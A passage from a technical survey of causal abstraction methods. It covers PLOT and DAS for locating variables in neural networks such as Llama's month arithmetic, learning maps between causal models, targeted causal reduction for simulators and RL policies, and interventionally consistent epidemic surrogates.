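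In the adder, swapping S in the high-level model raises the output by 6. In the network, swapping h₁ raises the output by 10, and swapping h₂ leaves it unchanged. PLOT records such changes for many pairs of inputs, which gives every high-level variable and every candidate part of the network an effect signature. It then matches the signatures by optimal transport. Each variable has a fixed amount of weight to distribute over the candidate parts, and PLOT minimizes the total difference between matched signatures, with each difference multiplied by the weight assigned to that match. For large searches, a variant allows irrelevant parts to receive almost no weight.

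PLOT keeps the parts with the most weight and uses new pairs to decide how many to swap and how strongly. It then measures the final IIA on a third set of pairs. PLOT can also search in stages, for example by first choosing a layer and then looking for smaller parts within it.

The candidate parts can be neurons or principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most. In the adder, if a, b and c vary independently and by the same amount, the principal components are exactly the directions of a + b and c. PLOT could then find S without learning a rotation. Real networks rarely fit this well, but principal components did better than neurons in both of the larger tasks that Chang and colleagues tried:

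| Task | Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | PLOT with neurons | 99.3% | 3.9 seconds |
| | DAS | 99.7% | 184 seconds |
| Adding two 4-bit numbers | PLOT with principal components | 93.6% | 20 seconds |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 99.1% | 15 seconds |
| | DAS everywhere | 99.1% | 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice | PLOT with principal components | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
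| | DAS everywhere | 89.6% | 510 minutes |

PLOT is therefore most useful for deciding where to run DAS. Using PLOT this way in the multiple-choice task was 20 times faster than running DAS everywhere and lost about 2 points of accuracy. PLOT alone had little advantage there, because learning which principal components to swap reached 85.7% accuracy in 15 minutes.

On the equality task, PLOT scored over 99% with single neurons, while the brute-force search that the 2023 paper compared with DAS reached only 60%. That search considered only groups of adjacent neurons, whereas PLOT can combine any neurons and weight them differently. The restricted search may therefore explain some of the earlier failure, although each paper trained its own networks.

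### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They asked it similar questions about weekdays and hours, and gave it ordinary sums. They ran DAS separately for each task and variable at the last text position, after every attention layer and every MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position independently. They tried up to 8 subspace sizes for months and weekdays and up to 16 for the other tasks.

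Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month had the predicted effect almost every time. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the resulting month was nearly 100%. Layer 18 therefore seems to combine the starting month with the number of months to add. The other tasks, including ordinary addition, showed the same pattern.

To find out if the tasks share a mechanism, the researchers copied activations from one task to another, using the subspaces that DAS had found for the answers in the two tasks. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February", which is the fourteenth month, counting past December. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, including those where the answer was too high by exactly 100.

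Sums of 3 and 15 both give March, but copying their activations into addition prompts produced different numbers. The subspace DAS had found for the resulting month therefore held the sum before Llama converted it into a month. The DAS training labels could not have revealed this, because they were the same for both sums. Llama also computed the correct sum for many questions it answered incorrectly. For months questions such as "twenty months after October", copying the activation into an addition prompt produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

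The researchers then traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Without the copying experiments, they might have concluded that this layer works directly with months, because that hypothesis had almost perfect scores.

### Learning from a list of possible answers

The methods so far need an algorithm that supplies the correct output for every swap. Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only this output and never the algorithm's internal steps. Their method therefore requires the researcher to provide only what they call a semantic program, which consists of a list of possible answers and a rule for how the answer should change after a swap.

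Suppose the base question is multiple choice with options labelled X, C, P and A, and the right option is second, so the answer is C. In the source question, the right option is fourth. If we swap in the position from the source question, the network should answer A. The researcher doesn't have to know the right answer to either question. The method takes the frozen network's probabilities for the four positions in the source question and trains a subspace so that the swap transfers these probabilities to the base question. The source questions can be random, so nobody has to prepare a list of suitable pairs.

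With the same number of training steps and examples, the method had an IIA of 90.2% for the position in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 91.7% for DAS. It did worse than DAS on all six tests about cities, partly because Gemma's probabilities are unreliable there. For continents, its most likely answer from the list is right for only 44% of prompts.

The method has an advantage when the network makes mistakes. Muratore and Mathis tested it on science questions for which it would be hard to write an algorithm. Gemma answered the source question incorrectly in 111 of the pairs. The swap should transfer these wrong answers, because it is meant to copy what the network computed. A subspace trained on the network's own probabilities transferred them 86% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on correct answers.

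They also changed the option labels without retraining. With lowercase letters in both questions, all the learned subspaces transferred the position every time. When the base question used digits, they succeeded only 45–49% of the time, even though Gemma answered 95% of such questions correctly. DAS had the same problem. The network must therefore use other information to answer questions with digits. Tests on new questions in the original format would not have revealed this.

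The full comparison on the benchmark required 1,188 training runs, and the whole project used about 200 GPU hours. The savings in human effort depend on the variable. Listing the labels of a multiple-choice question is easy, but for the carry in 47 + 28 the researcher has to list 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry. To do that, she must already know how to do the addition and what the carry contributes to it.

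## Learning the map between two causal models from data

Researchers can run a trained neural network as often as they like, with any intervention, to find where it stores a variable, but they can rarely experiment this freely on physical systems. Two laboratories may study the same manufacturing process with different instruments, or two teams of neuroscientists may divide the brain into regions of different sizes. Each group has its own model or data, but nobody knows exactly how one set of measurements corresponds to the other. A map between the two sets would let the groups combine their results, which is especially useful when experiments are expensive.

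The methods for learning such a map differ mainly in what they need at the start:

| The researcher has | The method learns |
|---|---|
| Both causal models and the grouping of variables | Which detailed values correspond to which coarse values |
| Both causal graphs and data from interventions | A map between the levels |
| Separate data without interventions and part of the grouping | A linear map |
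| Many detailed samples and a few paired ones | A linear map and both causal models |
| Detailed data, the grouping and a graph over the groups | The rules of the coarse model |

### Two complete models

*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues, 2023) starts with two known causal models whose variables take finitely many values. The researcher knows which detailed variables belong to each coarse variable, but not how the values of the detailed variables correspond to those of the coarse variable.

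The map for one coarse variable is a table of zeros and ones, with a column for each detailed value and a row for each coarse value. Every column has a single 1, in the row of the matching coarse value, and every row has at least one. The effects of setting X on an outcome Y also form a table, called μ in the detailed model and ν in the coarse one. Each column lists the outcome probabilities for one setting of X. The map is consistent for this intervention if

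α_Y μ = ν α_X,

where α_X and α_Y are the tables that translate X and Y. The two sides of the equation are the two routes that interventional consistency compares.

Fitting these tables to one intervention at a time can produce contradictions. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, and one laboratory labels each variable's values 0 and 1 while another labels them A and B. In both laboratories' models, Y takes the same value as X 90% of the time. Translating 0 as A or as B fits this equally well, as long as X and Y use the same translation. In the first model, setting Y to 0 gives Z = 1 in 10% of cases, and setting Y to 1 gives it in 60%. In the second, setting Y to A gives Z = B in 10% of cases, and setting Y to B gives it in 60%. Only translating 0 as A and 1 as B fits these effects, but a table for Y fitted only to interventions on X could translate 0 as B.

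Fitting the two interventions independently may therefore produce two different translations of Y. Fitting them in sequence, and keeping each table once it is learned, fails if the first step happens to produce the wrong translation. Zennaro and colleagues fit all the tables jointly, minimizing the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sides of the equation over all the relevant interventions.

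Even a joint fit may require a compromise, because values that can be merged for one outcome may have different effects on another, as with total cholesterol.

Trying every possible map is feasible only for small models. There are 55,980 ways to translate ten detailed values into three coarse ones so that every coarse value is used. With three such variables, there are about 175 trillion combinations. Zennaro and colleagues therefore let the table entries be fractions, which represent uncertain translations. An entry with adjustable weight w has the value exp(w/T) divided by the sum of these terms over its column. In a column with weights of 1 and 0, the entries are 0.73 and 0.27 if the temperature T is 1, but almost exactly 1 and 0 if T is 0.1. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights while a low temperature keeps the entries close to zero or one. The method also enforces surjectivity,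 which means that every coarse value is used.

Zennaro and colleagues applied the method to models of the coating process for electric vehicle batteries. The learned map let them relate small datasets that laboratories in France and the UK had collected through expensive experiments. The researchers believe this was the first real-world application of learning an abstraction between structural causal models.

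### Separate data from each level

D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* that complete causal models are rarely available outside such projects. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2024) requires the causal graphs instead of the complete models. Optimal transport finds the way to turn one probability distribution into another with the smallest total penalty, given a penalty for moving probability between each pair of values. It can therefore match detailed and coarse outcomes without using the rules that produced them. Matches for different interventions can still conflict, just as the tables can.

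D'Acunto and colleagues learn the map without graphs or interventions, and the two teams don't have to measure the same events. But the researcher must know at least part of the grouping. This is realistic for brain data, because a small region's location determines which lobe it belongs to. The version they tested also requires a linear map and normally distributed data.

Their semantic embedding principle restricts which maps are possible. If we translate a coarse description into a detailed one and then back again, we must recover the original coarse description. A round trip that starts from the detailed description can still lose information. They write the linear map as Y = VᵀX and use V for the translation in the other direction, so the principle becomes

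VᵀV = I,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrices that satisfy this equation form a curved surface called the Stiefel manifold, and the algorithms search for V on this surface. When every detailed variable belongs to one group, the equation means that the squared coefficients in each group add up to 1.

For example, Y = 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂ is allowed. A coarse value y becomes the detailed state (0.6y, 0.8y), and translating this back gives 0.36y + 0.64y = y. The total X₁ + X₂ is not allowed unless we divide it by √2, so whether a map is allowed depends on the units of the coarse variable.

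If the data are normally distributed around zero, their variances and covariances contain all the information about their distribution. The algorithms choose V to minimize the KL divergence between the coarse data and the coarsened detailed data, which is half of the following expression, up to a constant:

tr[(VᵀΣ_L V)⁻¹ Σ_H] + log det(VᵀΣ_L V)

Here Σ_L and Σ_H are the covariance matrices of the detailed and coarse data, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and det is the determinant. The expression is smallest when VᵀΣ_L V = Σ_H.

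Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent with variances of 1 and 4, and Y has a variance of 2.92. The coefficients a and b must then satisfy

a² + b² = 1
a² + 4b² = 2.92,

so a is 0.6 or −0.6, and b is 0.8 or −0.8. The researcher can also check in advance whether a map might exist. In this example, the variance of Y has to be between 1 and 4, which excludes the plain total, with its variance of 5.

The data in this example do not determine the signs of the map's coefficients. The variables 0.6X₁ + 0.8X₂ and 0.6X₁ − 0.8X₂ have the same variance, but raising X₂ by 1 raises the first by 0.8 and lowers the second by 0.8. A map can match the observed data perfectly and still predict the wrong effect of an intervention. If X₁ and X₂ were correlated, the two variances would differ, but a map with both signs reversed would still fit the data as well as the original. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that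 their problem has more than one solution and that only the true map guarantees interventional consistency.

Their simulations also show this difficulty. They reduced 12 detailed variables to 2, 4 or 6 coarse ones, simulating 30 maps for each size. They gave three algorithms the full grouping of the variables, ran each from 50 starting points and kept the best match. All three matched the distributions well, but with only 2 coarse variables the learned coefficients were far from the true ones, because many maps fitted the data. The coefficients got closer to the true ones as the number of coarse variables increased. This comparison used absolute values, so it would not have detected wrong signs.

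In a smaller test with 4 detailed and 2 coarse variables, D'Acunto and colleagues withheld the grouping of 25%, 50% or 75% of the detailed variables. Only the CLinSEPAL algorithm consistently assigned each detailed variable to a single group.

They then used CLinSEPAL on brain scans of one adult at rest. The detailed data covered 45 regions, which the coarse model grouped into 14 larger ones. With this grouping known, the algorithm recovered the true map. In a harder version, the 45 regions formed 8 functional networks, such as those for vision and movement, and the grouping was partly uncertain. The algorithm found the correct grouping when there was little uncertainty but made some mistakes when there was more.

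Only the detailed data came from the scanner. D'Acunto and colleagues generated the coarse data with a linear map that satisfied their principle. The experiment therefore tests whether the algorithm can recover such a map from realistic detailed data, but not whether such a map relates separate measurements of real brains.

### A few paired measurements

Finding the map is much easier if both teams have measured some of the same events. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, use a small set of these paired measurements and a large set of detailed measurements. Their method doesn't need graphs, interventions or a known grouping, but it assumes that both models and the map are linear.

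They first work out how the coefficients at the two levels must be related. Suppose Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃ + X₄, and the coarse rule says that each unit of Y₁ adds 2 units to Y₂. Adding a unit to X₁ alone then has to add 2 units to X₃ + X₄ in total, and so does adding a unit to X₂ alone. If X₃ also raises X₄ by one unit for each unit of its own, there are several ways to meet this requirement:

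| Detailed variable | Direct effect on X₃ | Direct effect on X₄ | Total effect on Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| X₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In general, the condition for a coarse effect of Yᵢ on Yⱼ is

Wᵢⱼ sⱼ = mᵢⱼ tᵢ.

The matrix Wᵢⱼ contains the direct effects of the variables in group i on those in group j, mᵢⱼ is the coarse coefficient, and tᵢ lists the weights of the detailed variables in Yᵢ. Each entry of the vector sⱼ is the total effect on Yⱼ of adding one unit to one variable in group j, including effects that pass through other variables in the group. In the example, sⱼ is (2, 1), because adding one unit to X₃ also adds one unit to X₄.

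The formula also explains why the total X₁ + X₂ failed as a cause of Y = X₁ + 2X₂. A linear coarse variable has to weight its parts in proportion to their effects, but the total weights X₁ and X₂ equally even though X₂ has twice the effect on Y. The same coarse variable can therefore work as a cause of several outcomes only if its parts' effects are in the same proportions for each outcome.

Massidda and colleagues assume that effects along different causal paths never cancel out. They prove that a coarse arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ requires every detailed variable in Y₁'s group to influence Y₂'s group along a path that avoids all other variables used in the coarse model. They also prove, for linear models and maps, Beckers and Halpern's conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive.

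Their algorithm, Abs-LiNGAM, uses a consequence of these results. If no directed path leads from one coarse variable to another, no detailed path can lead from the first variable's group to the second's. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit the map to the paired samples by least squares. Treat very small coefficients as zero and read the groups off the rest.
2. Apply the map to all the detailed samples to produce a large coarse dataset.
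3. Learn the coarse causal model from this dataset.
4. For each pair of coarse variables without a directed path between them, forbid paths between their groups in the same direction.
5. Learn the detailed causal model, leaving out the forbidden paths.

Steps 3 and 5 use DirectLiNGAM, an existing method that learns linear causal models from data without interventions. It assumes the noise is not normally distributed, because otherwise the direction of some arrows would be undetermined.

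The coarse graph can rule out many arrows before the search for the detailed graph begins. For example, 50 detailed variables have 2,450 possible arrows between them. If the variables form five groups of ten, each of the ten pairs of groups has 100 possible arrows in each direction. Because the coarse graph has no cycles, it forbids at least one direction for each pair, which excludes at least 1,000 arrows.

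Massidda and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated systems with 5 coarse variables and, in one experiment, 25 to 50 detailed ones. With too few paired samples, it excluded real paths and did worse than DirectLiNGAM alone. When the number of pairs approached the number of detailed variables, it recovered the detailed graph about as well as DirectLiNGAM in substantially less time. The coarse measurements in these main tests contained no error, which makes the map unusually easy to fit. Collecting the pairs can also be difficult because, as D'Acunto and colleagues note, the teams must coordinate closely.

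### Detailed data and a coarse graph

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim have the researcher define the coarse variables, without a coarse model or coarse measurements to match. She sorts the detailed variables into groups, then sorts each group's possible values into classes. For example, a study of a cancer drug might combine two doses into one variable, "treated", which is true only if a patient took both. These choices fix the map, leaving only the coarse rules to learn.

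If the detailed model is known and satisfies the abstract invariance condition, deriving the coarse model is simple, because any detailed values that match the coarse inputs lead to the same coarse result. Usually, though, the researcher has only data, often without interventions. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model that fits such data perfectly will almost never predict all the effects of interventions correctly unless the researcher adds causal assumptions.

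In their version of the drug study, 34% of patients take both doses, and about 85% of those patients recover. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug helps only them. If everyone took both doses, only 50% would recover.

Suppose the coarse model leaves out wealth and allows for a hidden common cause of treatment and recovery. In the data, treated patients who recover make up 29% of the population, but we can't tell what would happen to the untreated 66% if they took the drug. In one coarse model that fits all the data, none of them would recover, so treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 29%. In another, all of them would recover, which gives 95%.

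Adding wealth to the coarse model solves the problem. Half the population is wealthy. Among treated patients, 90% of the wealthy recover, compared with 10% of the others, so treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. This calculation needs no experiment, but it needs a graph that correctly shows no other common cause.

The researcher only has to draw this graph over the groups, not over all the detailed variables. Xia and Bareinboim prove that an effect can be inferred from the detailed data and the coarse graph exactly when standard methods can infer it from the coarsened data and the same graph. To check whether an effect can be inferred, they train two neural networks. Both must follow the graph and fit the coarsened data, but one makes the effect as large as possible and the other as small as possible. If the two answers agree, the effect is known. In the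 drug study without wealth, the answers would be 95% and 29%, so the method would not give an estimate.

They tested this on a simulated version of the restaurant study, estimating how a dish affects the chance of being overweight. The detailed model described the restaurant and the dish with 32 numbers each. The coarse model left out the restaurant and recorded only whether the dish was unhealthy, whether it had many calories and whether the customer was overweight. The gap between the largest and smallest answers closed quickly for the coarse model. Two models trained on the detailed variables did not close it within 1,000 training steps, and their estimates had much larger errors.

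The researchers gave the coarse model an advantage by specifying suitable classes of values in advance. If the detailed rules are unknown, no way of merging values is guaranteed to satisfy the abstract invariance condition. When the classes are unknown, Xia and Bareinboim therefore train one neural network to re-express the data in a form from which another can reconstruct the original. This form may be easier to work with, but it has to keep all the detail.

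They tested the method on images of real handwritten digits, with artificial colours that were correlated with the digit. An image generator that ignored causation produced similar images whether the digit was observed to be 0 or set to 0. The new method came closer to the correct images in both cases. Among the experiments by Xia and Bareinboim, Massidda and colleagues, D'Acunto and colleagues, and Zennaro and colleagues, only the battery application used real measurements at both levels.

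## Learning the causes of one chosen outcome

A researcher who runs a simulator may know which result she wants to explain but not which coarse variables would explain it. In targeted causal reduction, introduced by Kekić and colleagues, she specifies only the result, as a single number Y (such as the final speed of a system's centre of mass) computed from some of the simulator's variables. The method then learns one or more high-level causes of Y and the size of their effects. It uses many runs in which random shift interventions disturb the low-level variables, and doesn't need the simulator's equations or causal graph.

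The causes do not influence one another. With a single cause Z, the high-level model is

Y = αZ + β + R,

where R is random noise. Two sets of weights connect Z to the simulator:

Z = t₁X₁ + t₂X₂ + …
shift of Z = w₁i₁ + w₂i₂ + …

Here i₁ is the shift the researcher adds to the low-level variable X₁, and so on. The weights t form the state map and the weights w form the intervention map. Training adjusts both sets, along with α, β and the distributions of Z and R.

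### The consistency loss

For every shift i, the two routes of interventional consistency each give a joint distribution of Y and Z. The loss is the average KL divergence between these distributions:

L = E_i [ KL( τ(P_L(i)) ‖ P_H(ω(i)) ) ]

The loss is an average over P(i), the distribution from which the researcher draws the shifts. It is zero only if the high-level model is an exact transformation for almost all of these shifts. Unlike a worst-case error, it gives more weight to shifts that the researcher samples more often.

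The loss is the sum of two parts: one measures whether Z responds to shifts as the intervention map predicts, and the other measures whether the rule from Z to Y stays the same under every shift. The loss is at least as large as the average divergence for Y alone, so a model with a low loss must predict Y well. To make the calculation feasible, Kekić and colleagues treat all the distributions as normal, so only means, variances and covariances matter.

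The high-level model does not allow interventions on Y. If it did, it could match every change in Y by shifting Y directly, and Z would explain nothing.

### A case worked by hand

Suppose a simulator has these rules, where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1:

X₁ = U₁ + i₁
X₂ = 3X₁ + U₂ + i₂
Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + U₃

Shifting X₁ by 1 raises X₂ by 3, so Y rises by 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Shifting X₂ by 1 raises Y by 2. The average of Y is therefore 7i₁ + 2i₂.

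The average of Z = t₁X₁ + t₂X₂ is (t₁ + 3t₂)i₁ + t₂i₂. We can choose the units of Z so that α = 1, and then Z must respond to each shift exactly as Y does:

t₁ + 3t₂ = 7
t₂ = 2

This gives t₁ = 1, so Z = X₁ + 2X₂, and the shift of Z is 7i₁ + 2i₂. The rule for Y becomes Y = Z + U₃, and the loss is zero.

The two sets of weights differ because the state weights (1, 2) include only the direct effects of X₁ and X₂ on Y, while the intervention weights (7, 2) also include the effect that X₁ has through X₂. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y, only X₃ has a state weight, but all three variables have intervention weights.

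The total X₁ + X₂ is not a cause of Y here either, because raising it by one unit adds 1.75 to Y when we shift X₁ and 2 when we shift X₂.

Now suppose the researcher never shifts X₂. The condition t₂ = 2 disappears, and only t₁ + 3t₂ = 7 remains. The rule Y = Z + R must also hold in undisturbed runs, which requires the covariance of Y and Z to equal the variance of Z:

49 + 2t₂ = 49 + t₂²

This has two solutions, t₂ = 2 and t₂ = 0. Both Z = X₁ + 2X₂ and Z = 7X₁ now fit the data perfectly. The first model predicts that shifting X₂ changes Z and therefore Y, but the second predicts no effect because its Z does not include X₂.

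Kekić and colleagues prove that uniqueness fails in the same way whenever the researcher never shifts the variables just before the target. For a causal explanation, they prefer a Z made only of variables the researcher shifted, although the alternative predicts Y better. In the example, Z = 7X₁ predicts Y with an error variance of 5, compared with 1 for Z = X₁ + 2X₂.

### When the solution is unique

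The uniqueness theorem for a single cause makes three main assumptions:

- Every low-level rule is linear, with independent, normally distributed noise.
- The variables used to compute Y do not influence the other variables.
- The shifts reach all the other variables and are varied enough to separate their effects.

Shifts drawn from a continuous distribution around zero meet the third condition. A finite set of shifts also meets it if the set includes undisturbed runs and as many linearly independent combinations of shifts as there are variables to shift. In the two-variable example, it is enough to shift nothing in some runs, X₁ in others and X₂ in the rest. Under these assumptions, exactly one single-cause model has zero loss, apart from the choice of units for Z. The low-level model may contain cycles.

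A model with several causes must divide the low-level variables among them. This division is unique, up to the causes' order and units, if the model has the largest number of causes that still allows zero loss and effects along different causal paths do not cancel out. In the worked example, that number is one. Shifting X₁ also changes X₂, so the two cannot be separate causes.

The consistency loss allows two causes to use the same low-level variables, so training adds an overlap penalty. For each pair of causes, the penalty takes the absolute values of their weights and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, once for the state weights and once for the intervention weights. The cosine is 0 when the two causes put weight on different variables and 1 when the lists are identical. Training could also avoid overlap by giving one cause all the weights and leaving the others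 empty, so a second penalty favours causes of similar size.

### Tests on simulated systems

Kekić and colleagues first tested the method on random linear models that met the theorem's conditions. Over 20 runs, the learned weights converged to the theoretical solution. In another test, two separate chains of variables led to one target. The method learned two causes, one matching each chain. The state weights were concentrated on the last variable of each chain, while the intervention weights were spread along the chain.

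The next simulation broke the assumption of linear rules. A ball starts on the left of a landscape with two valleys and a hump between them. It receives a small random push at each time step, and friction slows it until it settles in one valley. Y measures which one. The ball's position just before the end predicts the final valley best, but by then a small push makes no difference. The learned weights were instead largest around the time the ball either crosses the hump or fails to.

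They also simulated four bodies joined by springs, with random changes to each body's velocity. The target was the speed of the centre of mass along a diagonal. The method learned two causes, which corresponded to the horizontal and vertical motion of the centre of mass. It weighted each body in proportion to its mass, which ranged from 0.17 to 1.5. This agrees with the physics, since changing the velocity of a heavier body moves the centre of mass more. Without the two penalties, the horizontal velocities near the end of the run appeared in both causes.

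In all these tests, the researchers could compare the learned causes with a known answer. They did not apply the method to a simulator whose main causes were unknown, and they note that the number of runs it needs could be a problem for large simulations.

### What the target leaves out

The choice of target determines which details the coarse model can ignore. In another experiment, eight masses formed two unconnected groups, and the target was the horizontal speed of the whole system's centre of mass. The method learned one cause for each group and ignored all vertical motion. If the target had been the vertical speed, it would have had to ignore horizontal motion instead.

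The resulting model can miss large side effects. In the worked example, shifting X₁ by 2 and X₂ by −7 shifts Z by 7 × 2 − 2 × 7 = 0, so the high-level model treats this as no intervention. But X₁ rises by 2 and X₂ falls by 1. The model correctly predicts that the average of Y stays the same, but it would mislead anyone who also cared about X₁. It also leaves out the effect of X₁ on X₂, because both are part of the same cause.

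When no exact solution exists, the learned effect also depends on the shifts. For example, if Y = X², Y rises by about 2 per unit of X when the shifts keep X near 1, and by about 6 when they keep X near 3. A linear high-level model can only use one number for this effect, and that number depends on the distribution P(i).

### Explaining a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that chooses actions from observed states, to collect as much reward as possible. The total reward shows how well a policy performs but not why. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use targeted causal reduction to find out. At each time step, they add a small random number to the policy's chosen action, then let the episode continue. The states, actions and rewards are the low-level variables, and Y is the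 total reward. The method learns a single cause Z.

With linear maps, raising a variable at a given time either always helps or always hurts. But for a robot arm, the best position is often in the middle. The new version therefore gives each variable at each time step its own curve, and Z is the sum of these curves. Researchers can plot the curves to see which values raise or lower Z, and when. The rule from Z to Y remains linear.

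With flexible curves, a state map can score well even if the distribution of Z has several peaks and is far from the normal distribution in the high-level model, because the loss compares only means, variances and covariances. Training therefore adds a penalty for how much the shape of this distribution differs from a normal curve.

Kekić and colleagues prove that the non-linear solution is also unique, up to the scale and zero point of Z. They assume that noise is added to each low-level rule, that the noise in the causes is independent of the noise in the rewards, that Z affects Y, and that an exact solution exists for every possible shift. Under these assumptions, if two state maps both fit, they must have the same average for every shift, so the average of their difference is always zero. This average is the difference blurred by the noise. Blurring by normally distributed noise never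 removes a pattern completely, so the difference must be zero everywhere.

This guarantee does not cover the experiments on policies. The theorem requires shifts of all sizes to every variable that could be part of Z, but the experiments shift only the actions, and only by small amounts. The researchers conjecture that if the shifts leave out some range of values, infinitely many state maps can have zero loss.

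The method recovered the right maps on ten random models that had an exact non-linear solution, each with nine low-level causes. This took 10 million different shifts and about 48 hours of computing per model. In a smaller test, the researchers varied the strength of the shifts while keeping the noise the same. The maps were hardest to recover when the shifts were weakest, which was also when the penalty on the shape of Z helped most. But with real policies, strong shifts change the behaviour that the researchers want to explain, so they chose the strength at which performance just began to suffer.

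They first studied two policies for swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there. Each episode lasted 200 steps. The shifts affected the first 75 steps, and Y was the reward from the remaining 125.

- Policy A earned more when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical, so nothing in it explains the difference.
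- Policy B often failed to hold the pendulum upright. It let the pendulum tip over in one direction and then swung it through a full circle to recover. The intervention map showed that pushing more in the opposite direction would have helped.

The linear method also detected the useful correction to policy B, but it missed the asymmetry in policy A. The random shifts cannot change where the pendulum starts, so the finding about policy A also relies on the random choice of starting positions.

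The second task was simulated table tennis, in which a robot arm with four joints tried to return balls to a target on the other side of the table. Z was higher when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived, and lower when the arm swung forward too early. It was also lower for balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. The researchers checked this against 400 balls that the robot had missed. More of them passed above the racket than below it, and more passed on the outer side than the inner side. The linear method correctly showed that the moments around contact mattered most, but not which positions were good or bad.

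These explanations required far more data than training the policies did. Training each pendulum policy took 1 million steps. To explain one of them, the researchers ran 100,000 different sets of shifts 100 times each, for a total of 10 million episodes and 2 billion steps.

### Surrogates for an epidemic simulator

Agent-based simulators model each person or firm separately, which makes them slow to run. Policymakers can use a faster model, called a surrogate, instead, but only if it correctly predicts the effects of the policies they are considering. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, train surrogates with the same kind of loss, an average KL divergence over sampled interventions. The surrogate has to predict a whole sequence of coarse variables that the researcher specifies in advance, rather than find the causes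 of a single number.

The simulator places people on a grid. At each step, each infected neighbour can independently infect a susceptible person. If that probability is 0.2 and two neighbours are infected, the person becomes infected with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Infected people eventually recover, and recovered people eventually become susceptible again. A lockdown sets the infection probability to zero for about five steps. The state map counts how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered. Training adjusts the surrogate together with an intervention map, which converts the simulator's probabilities into the surrogate's rates.

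Dyer and colleagues trained each surrogate in two ways. One training set contained only runs in which the probabilities stayed constant, and the other also contained lockdowns. They call the first kind of training observational, but point out that this is a misnomer, since they set the initial infections and the probabilities in every run. The table gives the median error over five repeats, with all values on the same scale:

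| Surrogate | Training data | Error on runs with and without lockdowns | Error on runs without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard epidemic equations | No lockdowns | 22.4 | 4.4 |
| | With lockdowns | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Neural network | No lockdowns | 49.4 | 2.9 |
| | With lockdowns | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Equations and neural network | No lockdowns | 18.5 | 2.5 |
| | With lockdowns | 3.4 | 3.6 |

The neural network trained without lockdowns was accurate on ordinary runs, but its error on the mixed runs was 14 times that of the same network trained with lockdowns. In one example, a lockdown starting at step 7 sharply reduced infections in the simulator. The combined surrogate predicted this correctly when trained with lockdowns, but when trained without them, it predicted that the lockdown would temporarily increase infections and then make little difference. Someone who relied on that prediction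 might have rejected an effective policy.

Including lockdowns in training made all three surrogates less accurate on ordinary runs. Dyer and colleagues describe this loss as minor, which is reasonable for the two surrogates with a neural network, but the error of the surrogate that uses only equations more than quadrupled. Training can adjust only the rates fed into these equations, so they have little room to fit runs both with and without lockdowns.

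An average loss can also hide a large error on a particular policy. Dyer and colleagues give a bound on how often this happens:

P(divergence ≥ ε) ≤ average cross-entropy / ε

Cross-entropy, which distributed alignment search also uses as its loss, is easier to estimate from runs than the divergence. But it includes the simulator's own randomness, so the bound can be very loose. If the simulator tosses a fair coin and the surrogate is perfect, the divergence is always 0, but the cross-entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. So the bound only guarantees that the chance of a divergence of at least 1 is no more than about 69%.

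The test lockdowns had the same length and the same range of starting times as the training lockdowns. The results therefore do not show how well the surrogates would predict a much longer lockdown, or one that only halves the infection probability.

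## Discovering coarse variables without a proposed model

Targeted causal reduction finds the causes of an outcome that someone has already chosen. When a method has no target outcome, proposed algorithm or coarse measurements to guide the search, many coarse models may fit, so it needs a principle for choosing among them. Some methods look for a few factors through which all influence passes, or for the directions in which the system varies most. Others group variables that respond to the same experiments, or keep a subset of a network's existing units.

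### Factors that carry all the influence

Saulus and colleagues use a few hidden factors of this kind as the coarse variables. If 100 neurons affect 100 others through a single factor, the graph needs 100 arrows into the factor and 100 out of it, instead of 10,000 between neurons. Saulus and colleagues consider this structure plausible for genes and neurons because many genes, and many neurons, have similar functions.

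Two matrices of zeros and ones describe such a graph. In Q, the entry Qᵢₖ is 1 if the variable Xᵢ is an input to factor k. In R, the entry Rⱼₖ is 1 if factor k affects Xⱼ. Together they determine the matrix A of direct effects between the detailed variables:

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ

The symbol ◇ stands for Boolean matrix multiplication, so Aᵢⱼ is 1 if at least one factor has Xᵢ as an input and affects Xⱼ, and 0 otherwise. The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors that can produce it, so a graph with few factors has low rank.

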